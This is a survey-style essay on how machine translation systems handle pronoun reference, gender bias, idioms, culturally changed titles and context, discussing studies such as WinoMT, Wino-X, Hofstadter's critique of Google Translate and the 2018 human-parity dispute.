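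Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues (2018), in *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution*, looked inside a model to see whether it did identify the noun. (Anaphora resolution means finding what a pronoun refers to.) They trained an English–Russian translator on 2 million examples from subtitles and gave it the previous English sentence through a single channel. For each word, the model combined two summaries:

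c = g × s + (1 − g) × k

Here s summarises the current sentence, k summarises the previous one, and g is a weight between 0 and 1 that the model computes. The model forms k using attention, a set of weights that determine how much each word of the previous sentence contributes. The previous sentence can affect the translation only through k, so the attention weights are better evidence of what the model used than they would be in an ordinary network.

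The training data had no labels showing which words were pronouns or what they referred to. Yet the model relied on the previous sentence most when translating "it", and "you" and "yours" also ranked near the top. The researchers then had people mark the noun that "it" stood for in a sample of sentences. The word with the highest attention weight matched the human choice in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the last noun in the previous sentence and 77% for a program built to resolve references.

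Context improved the translations most where the model's default pronoun would have been wrong. In sentences where "it" referred to a noun in the previous sentence, adding context raised BLEU from 21.8 to 26.6 when the Russian pronoun was feminine, but only from 26.9 to 27.2 when it was masculine. Without context, the model tended to write the masculine form, which is more frequent. Translations of sentences with "you" also improved. Voita and colleagues note that words such as "officer", "Mom" and "honey" in the previous sentence can indicate how familiar the speakers are with each other and the sex of the person addressed.

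This is good evidence that a translator can learn to link pronouns to nouns just by learning to translate. It doesn't show that the model can choose between two nouns when the choice depends on knowledge of the world. Position, number and the usual order of information in an English sentence may be enough to link the pronouns in most subtitles.

### When only world knowledge decides

The sentence about the trophy and the suitcase is a harder test, because it contains both nouns and the grammar allows "it" to refer to either. Emelin and Sennrich (2021), in *Wino-X*, built a collection of such cases. They started from an existing set of English sentence pairs in which changing a word or phrase, such as "large" to "small", changes what "it" refers to. They replaced the pronoun in each sentence with the noun it referred to, translated the sentence with Google Translate, and then replaced that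 noun in the translation with a pronoun of the right gender. They discarded any pair whose two nouns had the same gender in the target language, since the pronoun would not show which noun was meant. This left 3,774 sentences for German, and smaller sets for French and Russian.

Each sentence is a contrastive test with two translations that differ in the pronoun. Each noun is the right answer once per pair, so a system that always prefers one gender or position scores 50%. Bilingual speakers who tried 100 sentences per language averaged 84% for German, 88% for French and 87% for Russian. Some of their errors probably came from faults in the automatically built sentences.

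Emelin and Sennrich tested three neural translators for each language, ranging from a standard-sized model to a multilingual one also trained on large amounts of ordinary text. All nine results fell between 49.6% and 51.1%, with no visible difference from size or extra training text.

They then looked for the reason. The models preferred pronoun genders that were more frequent in the training data, as with *es* in ContraPro. The researchers also removed individual words from a model's input and measured how much the probability of the correct pronoun fell. Removing "large" or "small" should have had a much greater effect than removing an irrelevant word. The difference was small for every model, and in several cases not statistically significant.

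To test whether a preference for common pronouns was hiding an ability to reason, Emelin and Sennrich trained the larger models further on some of the balanced pairs. This reduced the gender preference of the German and Russian models by 71% and 73%, but raised accuracy by at most 3.2 points. Even with most of the preference gone, there was very little sign that the models could identify which object was too large.

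These results are for translators from 2021 and give little evidence about current language models, which learn from far more text. But they show that good general translation is possible without this ability. One of the German models had a BLEU score of 36.2 on ordinary news and still did no better than chance on sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase.

### The doctor, the nurse and the baker

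The usual guess about a person's gender reflects social expectations as well as word counts. Stanovsky and colleagues combined two earlier collections into WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences that each describe people by their occupations and include a pronoun. The pronouns refer to men and women almost equally often. The set also has about as many roles that match US employment statistics, such as a female nurse, as roles that go against them, such as a male receptionist.

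In the test, the system translates freely, and a program then finds the word for the person in the translation and checks its gender against the English. The test covered four commercial services, with eight target languages, and two research systems. Human judges agreed with the program about the gender 87% of the time and with each other 90% of the time. A few errors are unavoidable, because some words, such as the Spanish *sastre* (tailor), have no separate feminine form.

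The table shows some of the results. The gaps are differences in F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missing a gender and assigning it wrongly.

| System and target language | Correct gender | Advantage for men over women | Advantage for stereotypical roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate, Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google Translate, French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Microsoft Translator, German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |
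| Amazon Translate, Hebrew | 50.5% | 10.3 | 47.3 |
| SYSTRAN, Arabic | 47.0% | 49.4 | 5.3 |

Every system did better on stereotypical roles in every language. Comparing accuracy for men and women isn't enough to reveal this. Microsoft's German system was equally accurate for both and had the highest overall accuracy in the study, yet it was much better when a person's gender matched the stereotype for their job, as with female nurses, than when it didn't. SYSTRAN's Arabic system shows the opposite pattern, with a gap of only 5.3 between stereotypical and non-stereotypical roles. A system that made everyone male would show no gap, because it would get the male half of both groups right and the female half wrong. The small gap therefore probably reflects a strong male default and isn't evidence of fairness.

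In an additional experiment, the researchers put "pretty" before every woman's occupation and "handsome" before every man's. The pronoun already showed the person's sex, so a careful reader didn't need the adjective. But Google's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish and from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian. In one sentence, a janitor dislikes a baker "because she always messes up the kitchen". Google's Spanish translation made the baker male, *el panadero*, but then used *ella* (she). When "pretty" was added, the translation changed to the feminine *la panadera*. This suggests that the systems relied on cues like the adjective, which is next to the noun and needs no reasoning, whereas the pronoun helps only if the system works out whom it refers to.

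WinoMT mixes two kinds of sentence. Grammar identifies the doctor in "help her", but a reader has to consider why a janitor might dislike someone to identify the baker. A wrong answer could be a failure of grammar or of common sense. The difference in accuracy between stereotypical and non-stereotypical roles is more informative than the overall accuracy, because both require the same reasoning. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (2020) reports that the papers introducing the two original collections reached the same conclusion about programs that resolve references in English. Those programs relied more on correlations between occupations and pronouns than on the sentence itself.

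### Work since 2025

Later studies have found that the problem persists in newer systems. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (2025) adapted WinoMT to German and found persistent gender bias in five translation systems and one general language model. One language model from early 2025 is weak evidence about those of late 2026, but the result shows that general training did not automatically remove the bias.

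A paper on the WMT26 programme tried to train the right choice of pronoun directly. Dhankhar, Gain and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Global Quality and Pronoun-Specific Feedback for Context-Aware Machine Translation*, used NLLB-200, a dedicated translation system. For each English sentence, the model wrote up to ten German candidates, a program scored them, and the model then trained on the winner. The score had two parts:

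r = α × (overall quality) + β × (pronoun score)

Another model estimated the overall quality from the source and the candidate, without a reference translation. The pronoun score was positive if the candidate's pronoun matched the one in a human reference and negative if it didn't. Its size depended on how confident the model was at that point. The weights α and β set the balance between the parts.

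Optimizing for the pronoun score alone raised that score to 0.97 out of a possible 1 but ruined the rest of the translation. BLEU on the test set fell to 0.07, compared with 25.57 for a model that had only learned to use the previous sentence. Optimizing for overall quality alone gave a BLEU of 21.56, and combining the two gave 26.96. Dhankhar and colleagues warn that the pronoun score does not measure pronoun accuracy, so the gain in BLEU doesn't show how many more pronouns were right.

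The quality estimate could not have done this job alone, because it compared each candidate only with the current English sentence. If that sentence has "it" and the noun is in the previous one, *er*, *sie* and *es* all look like acceptable translations. "Obligatory Slots", another paper on the programme, concerns the general problem. According to its subtitle, under evaluation without references, "Dropping a Distinction the Source Never Made Is Free". A checker that looks for differences between source and translation cannot check a distinction the source never expressed, so using it to select or train translators does little to improve these choices. The programme also lists a study of gender bias in the evaluation metrics themselves, which would be a more serious problem, since a biased metric could reward the stereotype.

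### Inference or stereotype?

The line between inferring a fact and relying on a stereotype can be unclear, as it is in Winograd's own solution. He explained that councilmen are usually staunch advocates of law and order and hardly likely to be revolutionaries. This generalisation could be false of a particular council. In a novel about a revolutionary council that refuses a permit to a conservative women's league, *ils* might be right in both sentences.

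Knowledge of what is typical is useful in both cases, but it causes errors when it outweighs better evidence, as when a system reads "help her" and still makes the doctor a man. In the formula above, p(s | x) has to change when the text x contains a clue. A translator that writes *enfermera* for an unidentified nurse may only be choosing the more likely form, but it is ignoring the text if it keeps *enfermera* after the nurse has been called "he".

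One correct translation can't show whether a model used the evidence in the sentence or guessed, so a test has to compare sentences that differ only in that evidence. Winograd pairs do this by changing the word that determines what the pronoun refers to. WinoMT includes two sets of 1,584 sentences each that use the same occupations, with pronouns that fit gender stereotypes in one set and contradict them in the other. *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025) used these sets to test three neural translators. A model that uses the evidence should do about equally well on both sets, and its choice of gender should change when the pronoun does.

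By this standard, the translators of 2018 to 2021 could connect a pronoun with a noun in the previous sentence but showed almost no ability to choose between two nouns by common sense. Current language models may well do much better. The 2026 experiment in which models accepted new meanings for familiar words is encouraging, because it shows that a text can override what a model has learned to expect. But the researchers supplied those meanings, whereas the councilmen sentence doesn't state who feared violence. The model has to infer that before it can choose between *ils* and *elles*.

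## What do idioms, names and cultural references demand?

A translator has to have learned that "kick the bucket" means to die. The phrase has that meaning only because English speakers use it that way, so a translator can't work it out by reasoning, as someone can work out on first reading who feared violence in the sentence about the councilmen. Titles and references to local institutions also require knowledge of particular facts about a culture, and the translator then has to decide how much of that knowledge to pass on to the reader.

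### One idiom in French and German

An idiom is a phrase whose conventional meaning doesn't follow from the meanings of its parts. Suppose a character in a novel says, "My uncle kicked the bucket last spring." The translator has to notice that "kicked the bucket" is an idiom, know what it means, and choose how to translate it.

Recognizing an idiom depends on context, because the same words can be literal. *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?* (Dankers, Lucas and Titov, 2022) gives the example "When I kicked the bucket, it fell over". The bucket here is real, so the French translation needs *seau* and the German needs *Eimer*.

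"Kick the bucket" means to die, but its tone is too disrespectful for a letter of condolence. French *casser sa pipe* (to break one's pipe) and German *den Löffel abgeben* (to hand in the spoon) have the same meaning and are about as disrespectful, so they suit the character. The plain verbs *mourir* and *sterben* are accurate but lose the tone. A word-for-word translation would suggest that the uncle had kicked an actual bucket.

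Dankers and colleagues list five strategies described by the translation scholar Mona Baker. A translator can use an idiom with the same meaning and form, use one with the same meaning but a different form, copy the original, paraphrase it, or leave it out. When the target language has no matching idiom, paraphrase is the most common strategy. The sentence after the idiom can also affect the choice. If the nephew adds that at least the bucket was empty, the translator has to keep the bucket, invent a joke about a pipe or a spoon, or drop the joke.

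### Why translation networks took idioms literally

Dankers and colleagues studied Transformers that translated English into seven European languages. They used about 37,000 sentences containing one of 1,482 idioms, each labelled as figurative or literal. A program counted a translation as word for word if it contained a literal equivalent of one of the idiom's key words, such as "bucket", and otherwise as a paraphrase. Depending on the language, the Transformers translated 76% to 82% of the figurative idioms word for word, compared with 91% to 95% of the literal phrases.

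The figure of 76% to 82% is not an error rate, because a word-for-word translation can be correct. "Hand in hand" is *Hand in Hand* in German too, and the program would count that translation as word for word. The study also did not check whether the paraphrases were correct. But the networks clearly paraphrased far too rarely, since most English idioms do not have a word-for-word equivalent in every one of these languages.

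The researchers then compared the figurative idioms that a network paraphrased with the literal phrases that it translated word for word. In the encoder, which processes the source text, the words of a paraphrased idiom had higher attention weights for one another and lower ones for the rest of the sentence, as if the network were handling the idiom as one word. The decoder, which produces the translation, drew less on the idiom's noun and more on the marker at the end of the source sentence. Dankers and colleagues infer that the decoder retrieved the paraphrase much as a language model would, with little help from the source. This makes sense because a network has to store an idiom's meaning whole. The lower attention to context is more surprising, because readers use context to tell whether a phrase is figurative or literal.

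Attention weights alone do not show what caused a translation. The researchers therefore trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's internal states whether it would paraphrase an idiom. They then removed the information the classifiers had used and reran the translations. On average, 27% to 40% of an idiom's paraphrases, depending on the language, became word-for-word translations. In one sentence, management was absent "across the board" in Britain. The Danish translation changed from the correct *over hele linjen* (along the whole line) to *på tværs af bestyrelsen*, which refers to a board of directors.

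As a control, the researchers removed information about how common the words were. This had nearly the same effect, turning 27% to 34% of the paraphrases literal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that idiomatic translations were easy to disrupt, but weaker evidence that they had isolated the network's signal for figurative language.

### Testing newer models

Language models have become better at idioms, but many of the programs that score translations still favour literal ones. *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) paired English sentences with an idiomatic and a literal translation in each of nine languages, and tested eleven metrics and ten language models acting as judges. Most of them, especially the older metrics and smaller models, gave the literal translation the higher score. Only the language model Gemma-4-31B and the XL and XXL versions of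 the metric MetricX-24-Hybrid consistently favoured the idiomatic one. Gemma-4-31B was also the only one that reliably ranked translations that fell between the two.

Developers also use such scores to train models, as Dhankhar and colleagues did for pronouns. Training on a score that favours literal translations of idioms could make a model translate more literally.

A bad translation doesn't reveal whether the model missed the idiom, misunderstood it or chose a poor equivalent. Several tests therefore separate these steps:

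- **Noticing.** *IdiomX A Multilingual Benchmark for Idiom Understanding, Retrieval, and Interpretation* (2026) includes a task in which a model only has to label an expression as figurative or literal. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) instead examines which words a model expects next, using 245 idioms that people also find plausible when read literally. If someone kicked the bucket because he was "old" or "sick", he died. If he was "angry" or "mad", there was a real bucket.
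- **Knowing the meaning.** *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers four interpretations, two figurative and two literal, so guessing gives 25%. A model that treats every idiom as figurative will fail when the context is literal.
- **Choosing an equivalent.** *FFE-Hallu* (2026) gives six language models English idioms and asks for the Persian counterparts. It also asks whether invented Persian sayings are real, since a model that accepts them may attribute a meaning to words that have none.

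Researchers have only recently built tests of this kind for spoken varieties with less written material. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) introduces the first test for translating figurative expressions from Moroccan Arabic and uses it to compare 19 language models and translation systems.

### Names that change between cultures

Translators can often copy a name, but publishers and film distributors like to change titles. J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye* is *Il giovane Holden* (young Holden) in Italian and *L'attrape-cœurs* (the heart-catcher) in French. *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (Conia, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an Italian question about the book's plot. A literal translation would be grammatical English but would ask about *The Young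 Holden*, a novel that does not exist.

To test this, they collected more than 50,000 short English questions about books, films, people, dishes and other things, with human translations into ten languages. They selected names that differ greatly between English and four other European languages. A translation counted as correct if it contained a name that native speakers had approved. NLLB-200, a dedicated translation system, got 17.9% of the names right and GPT-4 got 25.3%. Because the test used difficult names, these figures are a poor guide to how the systems handle names in general.

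The two systems scored 81.9 and 82.1 on COMET, a neural metric that compares whole translations with human ones. A translation with the wrong title can be otherwise excellent, so the mistake barely lowers this kind of score. But the person who asked about the novel would still get an answer about the wrong book, or no answer.

### What looking things up adds

Conia and colleagues also built a translator that looks names up in Wikidata, a public database with names and descriptions of millions of things in many languages. It first converts the source sentence and each database entry into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and compares them by cosine similarity:

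s(e, t) = (e · t) ÷ (‖e‖ × ‖t‖)

Here e is the vector for the entry and t is the vector for the text. The score is highest when the vectors point in the same direction. The descriptions help distinguish entries with the same name, such as a novel and its film. The program takes the three best entries and adds their names in both languages to the source text. It also passes their vectors to the translation network, which the researchers had trained to use these hints.

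Adding lookup raised NLLB-200's accuracy from 17.9% to 41.1%, well above GPT-4's, but the benefit varied by language. In Thai, the system with lookup got 39.6% of the names right, compared with 5.4% for GPT-4. In Chinese, it got only 10.6% right, compared with 19.9% for GPT-4.

The search caused only a minority of the remaining errors, and the translator often wrote something else even when it was given the right name. The right entry was among the top three search results in 92.1% of cases, and supplying the correct entry every time improved the average score by only 11.6%.

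Stronger language models handled the names much better in *SemEval-2025 Task 2* (Conia, Li and colleagues, 2025), a competition that used the same questions. Some systems received the Wikidata entry for the name in each question, while others had to identify it themselves. The table shows four of the 53 official results.

| System and team | Source of the name | Names correct | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
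| PromptGPT, UAlberta | The language model's own knowledge | 46.7% | 91.9 |
| Salt-Full-Pipeline, SALT | Found the entry itself | 77.1% | 91.8 |
| WikiGPT4o, UAlberta | Organisers supplied the entry | 88.1% | 95.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-LoRA, Pingan Team | Organisers supplied the entry | 89.1% | 94.7 |

UAlberta's two systems differ by 41.4 percentage points. Part of this gap came from supplying the identity of the book or film the question was about, which a translator in ordinary use has to find out. SALT's result shows that a system can identify the work on its own and still get most of the benefit. The gain also depends on the baseline. Xu, in *Wikidata-Driven Entity-Aware Translation*, reports improvements of up to 63 points over baseline systems.

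Even the best system got about 11% of the names wrong after receiving the correct entry. According to Conia and colleagues, the model sometimes translated the original name literally because the official one was so different, and sometimes failed to fit the official name into the sentence. A German question about the author of *Der Fänger im Roggen*, for example, might need the genitive *des Fängers im Roggen*. *CHILL at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) describes one remedy, in which the language model checks its own translation for the right name and overall quality, then revises it. This system got 88.5% of the names right after revision.

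A translator therefore does not have to store every title in its network, but it must recognise a title, identify the work and avoid translating the words one by one.

### Hofstadter's case against Google Translate

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University who had translated Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* into English verse, thought that the trouble went deeper than missing facts. In *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (2018), an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that a human translator forms an idea of the situation and then expresses that idea in another language. Google Translate, he wrote, only related words to other words. He therefore did not expect even a vastly larger database to solve the problem, because the program would still lack ideas. He tested it on passages in several languages:

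- A couple has "his towels and her towels". French possessives agree with the thing owned, so Google's *ses serviettes et ses serviettes* lost the contrast. Hofstadter's version added *à elle* (hers) and *à lui* (his).
- In a German book about Vienna, nationalist professors want to keep the "Ungeraden" out of the universities. Google chose "odd", the usual translation, as in odd numbers. Hofstadter wrote "undesirables", which he had inferred from the situation.
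- The same passage mentions young scholars who do not yet have their *Habilitation*. Google kept the word. Hofstadter explained that they had not earned the right to teach university classes, because few English readers would know the term.
- In a Chinese memoir, a man who has joined the committee translating Mao's works says that a friend expects him to become a *nan shufang xingzou*. Google wrote "South study walking". Hofstadter did not know the phrase either, but a web search told him that it was an aide who helped the Qing emperor to write official statements. He translated it as "South Study special aide".

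Hofstadter's examples are good evidence that Google Translate made serious mistakes in 2018, but weaker evidence of why it made them. A machine translation researcher, commenting on Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), objected that Hofstadter could only guess at the causes of individual errors. The network could in theory have used the context to translate "Ungeraden", but many things might have prevented it from doing so. The Chinese example also shows that a person with plenty of ideas can lack the necessary fact. Hofstadter regretted that Google Translate could not use Google's search engine as he had. The systems that consult Wikidata now do something similar.

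Later tests found the same kinds of weakness in sentences other than Hofstadter's. In *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, Davis (2023) tried six systems on short texts. For "The soup is hot because it contains jalapenos", only DeepL used the Spanish *picante* (spicy). The others, including ChatGPT, used *caliente*, which refers to temperature. ChatGPT failed on 13 of 20 items, but Davis had picked many of the sentences because ChatGPT or DeepL got them wrong, and warned against treating the collection as a benchmark. The results are also too old to show much about the models of late 2026.

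In August 2022, Hofstadter wrote a paragraph of invented words that looked Swedish, in the manner of Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", and gave it to Google Translate, DeepL and Baidu. He described the test in *wacky jabber*, an essay for Inference. A faithful translation would have been funny nonsense in English, but all three programs produced mostly real English words, apparently because they treated the inventions as misspellings.

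By 2023 he had changed his mind about the newest systems. In the interview *Doug Hofstadter*, he told Amy Jo Kim that symbols have meaning when they track things in the world coherently over a long time. He thought that much of chatbots' output now met this standard, despite some nonsense, so he had to "start assigning meaning" to their symbols. He reasoned that if there was meaning, there were also ideas and some degree of thinking.

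This was a reasonable response to the systems' progress. The 2018 essay claimed that translating well takes understanding and that Google's program had none. Hofstadter had never thought it impossible for machines to understand. If a system translates all his examples and new ones like them well, either it has some of the understanding he had in mind or good translation needs less of it than he thought. Good translations alone are not enough to determine which is true, and they certainly do not show that the system has experiences.

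In a July 2023 essay, reprinted in China Heritage's *The Other China*, he described writing to the family of an Italian friend who had died. He spent hours on the letters and felt that the effort made the words his own. A translation program would have given him "slick but soulless text". Better accuracy would not answer this objection, because he wanted the family to receive something he had written himself.

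### The right translation depends on the reader

People who know all the relevant facts can still disagree about a translation. Victor Mair, a scholar of Chinese who wrote the Language Log reply, also translated Hofstadter's Chinese passage. He translated *nan shufang xingzou* as "the emperor's literary aide", while one commenter wrote that the man worked "on the Chairman's personal staff". Hofstadter's "South Study special aide" preserves the historical title but gives English readers little idea of the job, which Mair's version makes clear. The commenter's version is the easiest to follow, but it loses the comparison between working for Mao and serving an emperor.

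A similar dispute arose over "Ungeraden". Two commenters thought that the book's author, the mathematician Karl Sigmund, had coined a metaphor from odd numbers, and that Hofstadter's "undesirables" lost it. One suggested "odd figures", which is close to the translation Hofstadter had mocked. Sigmund, however, had checked Hofstadter's version. Even a translator who understands the joke has to decide whether keeping it justifies an awkward English phrase.

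The choice can be written as a formula. Let m stand for a possible meaning of the source text x. Let U(y, m) measure how well a translation y serves its reader and purpose if m is the intended meaning. The best translation is the one with the highest value of

Σₘ p(m | x) × U(y, m)

World knowledge improves the probabilities p(m | x) and helps predict what a reader will understand, but it cannot determine how much a joke, a tone or a short sentence matters. The British dish toad in the hole, for example, is sausages baked in batter. A French menu should mention the sausages, since diners need to know what they are ordering. In a novel about an English boarding school, the odd name may matter more than the recipe.

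A client may insist on one of two equally accurate terms, which makes the other wrong for that job. A terminology competition in WMT (2025) tested how well systems use additional information about how to translate special terms in fields such as finance and law. General language models can also take such preferences as written instructions.

Other readers need only the gist. Mair used Google Translate to skim German newspapers and translated an article carefully himself if it seemed important. But a rough translation can end up being used where an accurate one is needed. One of Mair's readers remembered a philosophy course in 2010 whose professor had unknowingly assigned a Google translation of Gottlob Frege's essay *Über Sinn und Bedeutung*. Frege distinguishes an expression's *Sinn* (its sense) from its *Bedeutung* (the thing it refers to). According to the translation, "morning star" and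 "evening star" had the same meaning, but not the same meaning. Students could tell from this that the essay was about language, but they couldn't learn the distinction they were supposed to study.

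## How often does ordinary text need this knowledge?

Bar-Hillel did not know how often sentences like "The box was in the pen" occur. Test sets for ambiguous words and pronouns cannot measure this, because their makers chose sentences that contain these difficulties. Most researchers who have studied ordinary text have counted something easier to recognise, namely sentences that a translator cannot get right without seeing the sentences around them.

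Needing context in this sense overlaps with needing world knowledge, but they are different, as these examples for translation into German show:

| English text | Needs another sentence? | Needs world knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| "The door is open." | No | No |
| "It is open", after a sentence about a door | Yes, to choose *sie* for the door | No |
| "The box was in the pen." | No | Yes, the usual sizes of boxes and pens |
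| "It was too large", after "The trophy did not fit into the suitcase" | Yes | Yes |

### Sentences that depend on their neighbours

In *When a Good Translation is Wrong in Context*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained a system to translate English film and television subtitles into Russian one sentence at a time. People then judged its translations of 2,000 pairs of consecutive sentences. In 11% of the pairs, at least one translation was bad on its own. In another 7%, both translations were good on their own but did not fit together.

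The 7% is a conservative figure, because the annotators marked a pair as wrong only if no further context could have made the two translations compatible. It also counts only one system's failures, so it leaves out sentences that depended on context but that the system happened to translate correctly.

Few of these failures resemble Bar-Hillel's example. Ambiguous words caused only 9% of them, or about 13 of the 2,000 pairs. The largest group, 37%, were mainly switches between the polite and familiar "you" or between a male and a female speaker. Another 29% came from words the English left out. For example, after "you saw what happened", the system translated "We all did" as "We all wanted to". Inconsistent translations of repeated names and phrases made up 14%.

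*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) searched for context-dependent words without deciding beforehand what kinds to look for. The researchers used transcripts of TED talks and their translations from English into 14 languages. For each language, they trained a model that could translate a sentence either alone or with up to three preceding sentences of the translation. They then measured how much this context C changed the probability of each word yᵢ in the human translation:

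score = log [p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x, C) ÷ p(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁, x)]

For example, if the context raises the probability of French *elles* from 0.2 to 0.8, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. A word that the context does not affect scores 0. The researchers examined the words with high scores and found five main causes: consistent wording, politeness, pronouns, omitted words and verb forms. Verb forms matter in Spanish, for instance, which has several past forms where English has one.

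They also wrote programs to tag such words in 3,385 test sentences. The Japanese translation had 3,328 words marking formality, almost one per sentence, while the Spanish had 86. The programs tagged 398 pronouns in German and 1,591 in French. These are counts of words, so they do not give the share of sentences that need context. A tag also shows only that earlier text could matter, since the most common translation may be correct anyway. The paper does give a share for omitted words, which its detector found in 4.5% of the English sentences.

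Three other studies used different methods. Wicks and Post (*Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production*, 2023) wrote grammatical rules to search millions of lines of subtitles. Castilho, Popović and Way (*On Context Span Needed for Machine Translation Evaluation*, 2020) showed people single English sentences and asked whether they could translate each one confidently enough for publication. Jin, He and colleagues (*Challenges in Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation*, 2023) had bilingual annotators examine 200 sentences from Chinese web novels.

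| Study | Texts | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | English–Russian subtitles | Pairs with translations that are good alone but not together | 7% |
| Wicks and Post | Subtitles in English and seven other languages | Lines that match any of the rules | 2.5% (Italian) to 25% (Russian) |
| Wicks and Post | The same subtitles | Lines that need a particular earlier noun or verb | 0.2% to 0.8% |
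| Castilho and colleagues | Reviews, subtitles and *Alice in Wonderland*, for 18 target languages | Sentences that over 40% of respondents could not confidently translate alone | About a third |
| Jin and colleagues | Chinese–English web novels | Sentences that need another sentence | 59.5% |

The shares range from 0.2% to almost 60% mainly because the studies counted different things. Wicks and Post's rules treat every "you" as ambiguous if the other language has a polite form, and "you" is common in film dialogue. In the novels, 99 of the 119 context-dependent sentences contained a name that had to match its translation elsewhere, and 64 lacked a pronoun that English requires. Only 11 of the 200 sentences (5.5%) had an ambiguous word or phrase that needed context.

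Respondents in the survey by Castilho and colleagues sometimes rejected a sentence because its English was faulty or because they didn't know a word. The target language also mattered. "So I ordered a replacement" is easy to translate into Portuguese, but the Serbian verb form depends on whether the customer is a man or a woman, which the rest of the review didn't indicate.

### Counting world knowledge directly

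None of these five studies counted the sentences that need world knowledge. *How Much Context Span is Enough?* (Castilho, 2022) comes closest. It used 60 English documents with 3,710 sentences, including news, reviews, fiction and medical texts. Annotators had marked 1,353 places where a translator into Brazilian Portuguese could not choose a translation from the sentence alone. For each one, Castilho looked for the shortest stretch of text that settled the choice.

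Earlier sentences were enough in 67% of the cases and later ones in 22%. The median distance was two sentences, although one ambiguous word in a play depended on a line 435 sentences earlier. Only 15 cases (1.1%) needed information from outside the document. Nine of these were ambiguous words, four were technical terms and two involved gender. The share was highest in news texts, at 12 of 274 cases (4.4%).

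The 15 cases affect at most 0.4% of the sentences. But this count is a minimum, because the annotators ignored every problem that a reader could solve without context from other sentences, such as the box in the pen, the trophy and the suitcase, and many idioms.

The count also covers only facts missing from the document, but a translator may need world knowledge to use the facts that are there. In one text, the writer says "I LOST IT" after someone asks, "So you think this is funny?!" The surrounding story shows that the writer hasn't lost an object, but the translator still has to know that "lose it" can mean losing control.

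The share of ordinary text that needs world knowledge is therefore unknown, and it also depends on what counts as world knowledge. It is large if knowing that people drink whiskey counts, and much smaller if only facts that overturn the most likely translation count.

### Why averages hide the problem

Even if few sentences need world knowledge, errors in them can affect many documents. If 5% of sentences need it and a system translates 80% of those correctly, the system makes such an error in 1% of all sentences. If each error takes 40 points off a sentence's score out of 100, the average score falls by only 0.4 points. Yet a document of 50 sentences has about a 40% chance of containing at least one such error.

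In general, if q is the share of sentences that need the knowledge, a is the system's accuracy on them and n is the number of sentences, the chance of a document without such errors is

(1 − q × (1 − a))ⁿ

With q at 5%, the results are:

| Accuracy on the 5% | 10 sentences | 50 sentences | 300 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 95% | 98% | 88% | 47% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 98% | 86% |

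At Castilho's minimum of 0.4%, with 80% accuracy, about 4% of 50-sentence documents and 21% of 300-sentence documents would contain an error. A reader who needs one reliable contract or medical leaflet therefore learns little from a system's average score per sentence.

The formula assumes that errors occur independently, but in practice they probably cluster. A system that misunderstands cricket will make several mistakes in a match report and none in a recipe. If the errors in the first example always came in groups of five, with the same average per sentence, about 90% of the 50-sentence documents would have none, and the rest would have at least five each.

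### The 2018 dispute over human parity

In 2018, a Microsoft team led by Hany Hassan announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. The team had asked bilingual crowd workers to score the accuracy of single sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. It defined parity as finding no statistically significant difference between the scores for human and machine translations. Such a test can miss a real difference, so parity in this sense does not show that the two are equally good.

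Läubli, Sennrich and Volk tested the claim in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), using translations that Hassan's team had released. They asked professional translators to choose the better of a human and a machine translation, with ties allowed. Some judged accuracy by comparing both versions with the Chinese, while others saw only the English and judged how well it read. The translators judged both single sentences and whole articles, which averaged about eight sentences. The table leaves out the ties.

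| What the translators judged | Preferred the human version | Preferred the machine version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 86 | 103 |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 104 | 74 |
| Quality of the English, single sentences | 106 | 66 |
| Quality of the English, whole articles | 99 | 44 |

The machine's small lead in accuracy on single sentences was not statistically significant, which agrees with Microsoft's result. When judging whole articles, however, the translators significantly preferred the human version. This preference probably came from seeing the whole article rather than from the judges' greater expertise, since these professionals also found no clear difference between single sentences. The study was small, and the translators often disagreed with one another.

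In one article, the human translator always called a new app "WeChat Move the Car". The machine, which translated each sentence separately, called it "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A judge who sees only one of these sentences may find nothing wrong with the name. "Twitter" is a factual mistake, but the main fault is inconsistency, which a system could avoid by using its translations of earlier sentences. The result is therefore better evidence that context matters than that the machine lacked world knowledge.

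Antonio Toral and colleagues separately reassessed the claim the same year. According to Castilho and colleagues, Toral's team showed judges consecutive sentences instead of random ones and found that the added context helped people assess the translations.

The organisers of WMT responded in 2019 by showing judges each sentence within its document for some languages. By 2025, the competition used multi-paragraph documents, and Kocmi and colleagues found the human translation in the top-ranked group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. The 2018 dispute is therefore weak evidence on whether people still translate better than machines. Its lasting result is that judging single sentences can hide errors that are obvious in a whole document.

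### Estimating difficulty from the source text

Judging whole documents is expensive, and many texts are so easy that they don't distinguish good systems from excellent ones. In the 2024 competition, the best system for each language almost always scored at least 90 out of 100. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) describes a way to find harder texts before anyone translates them.

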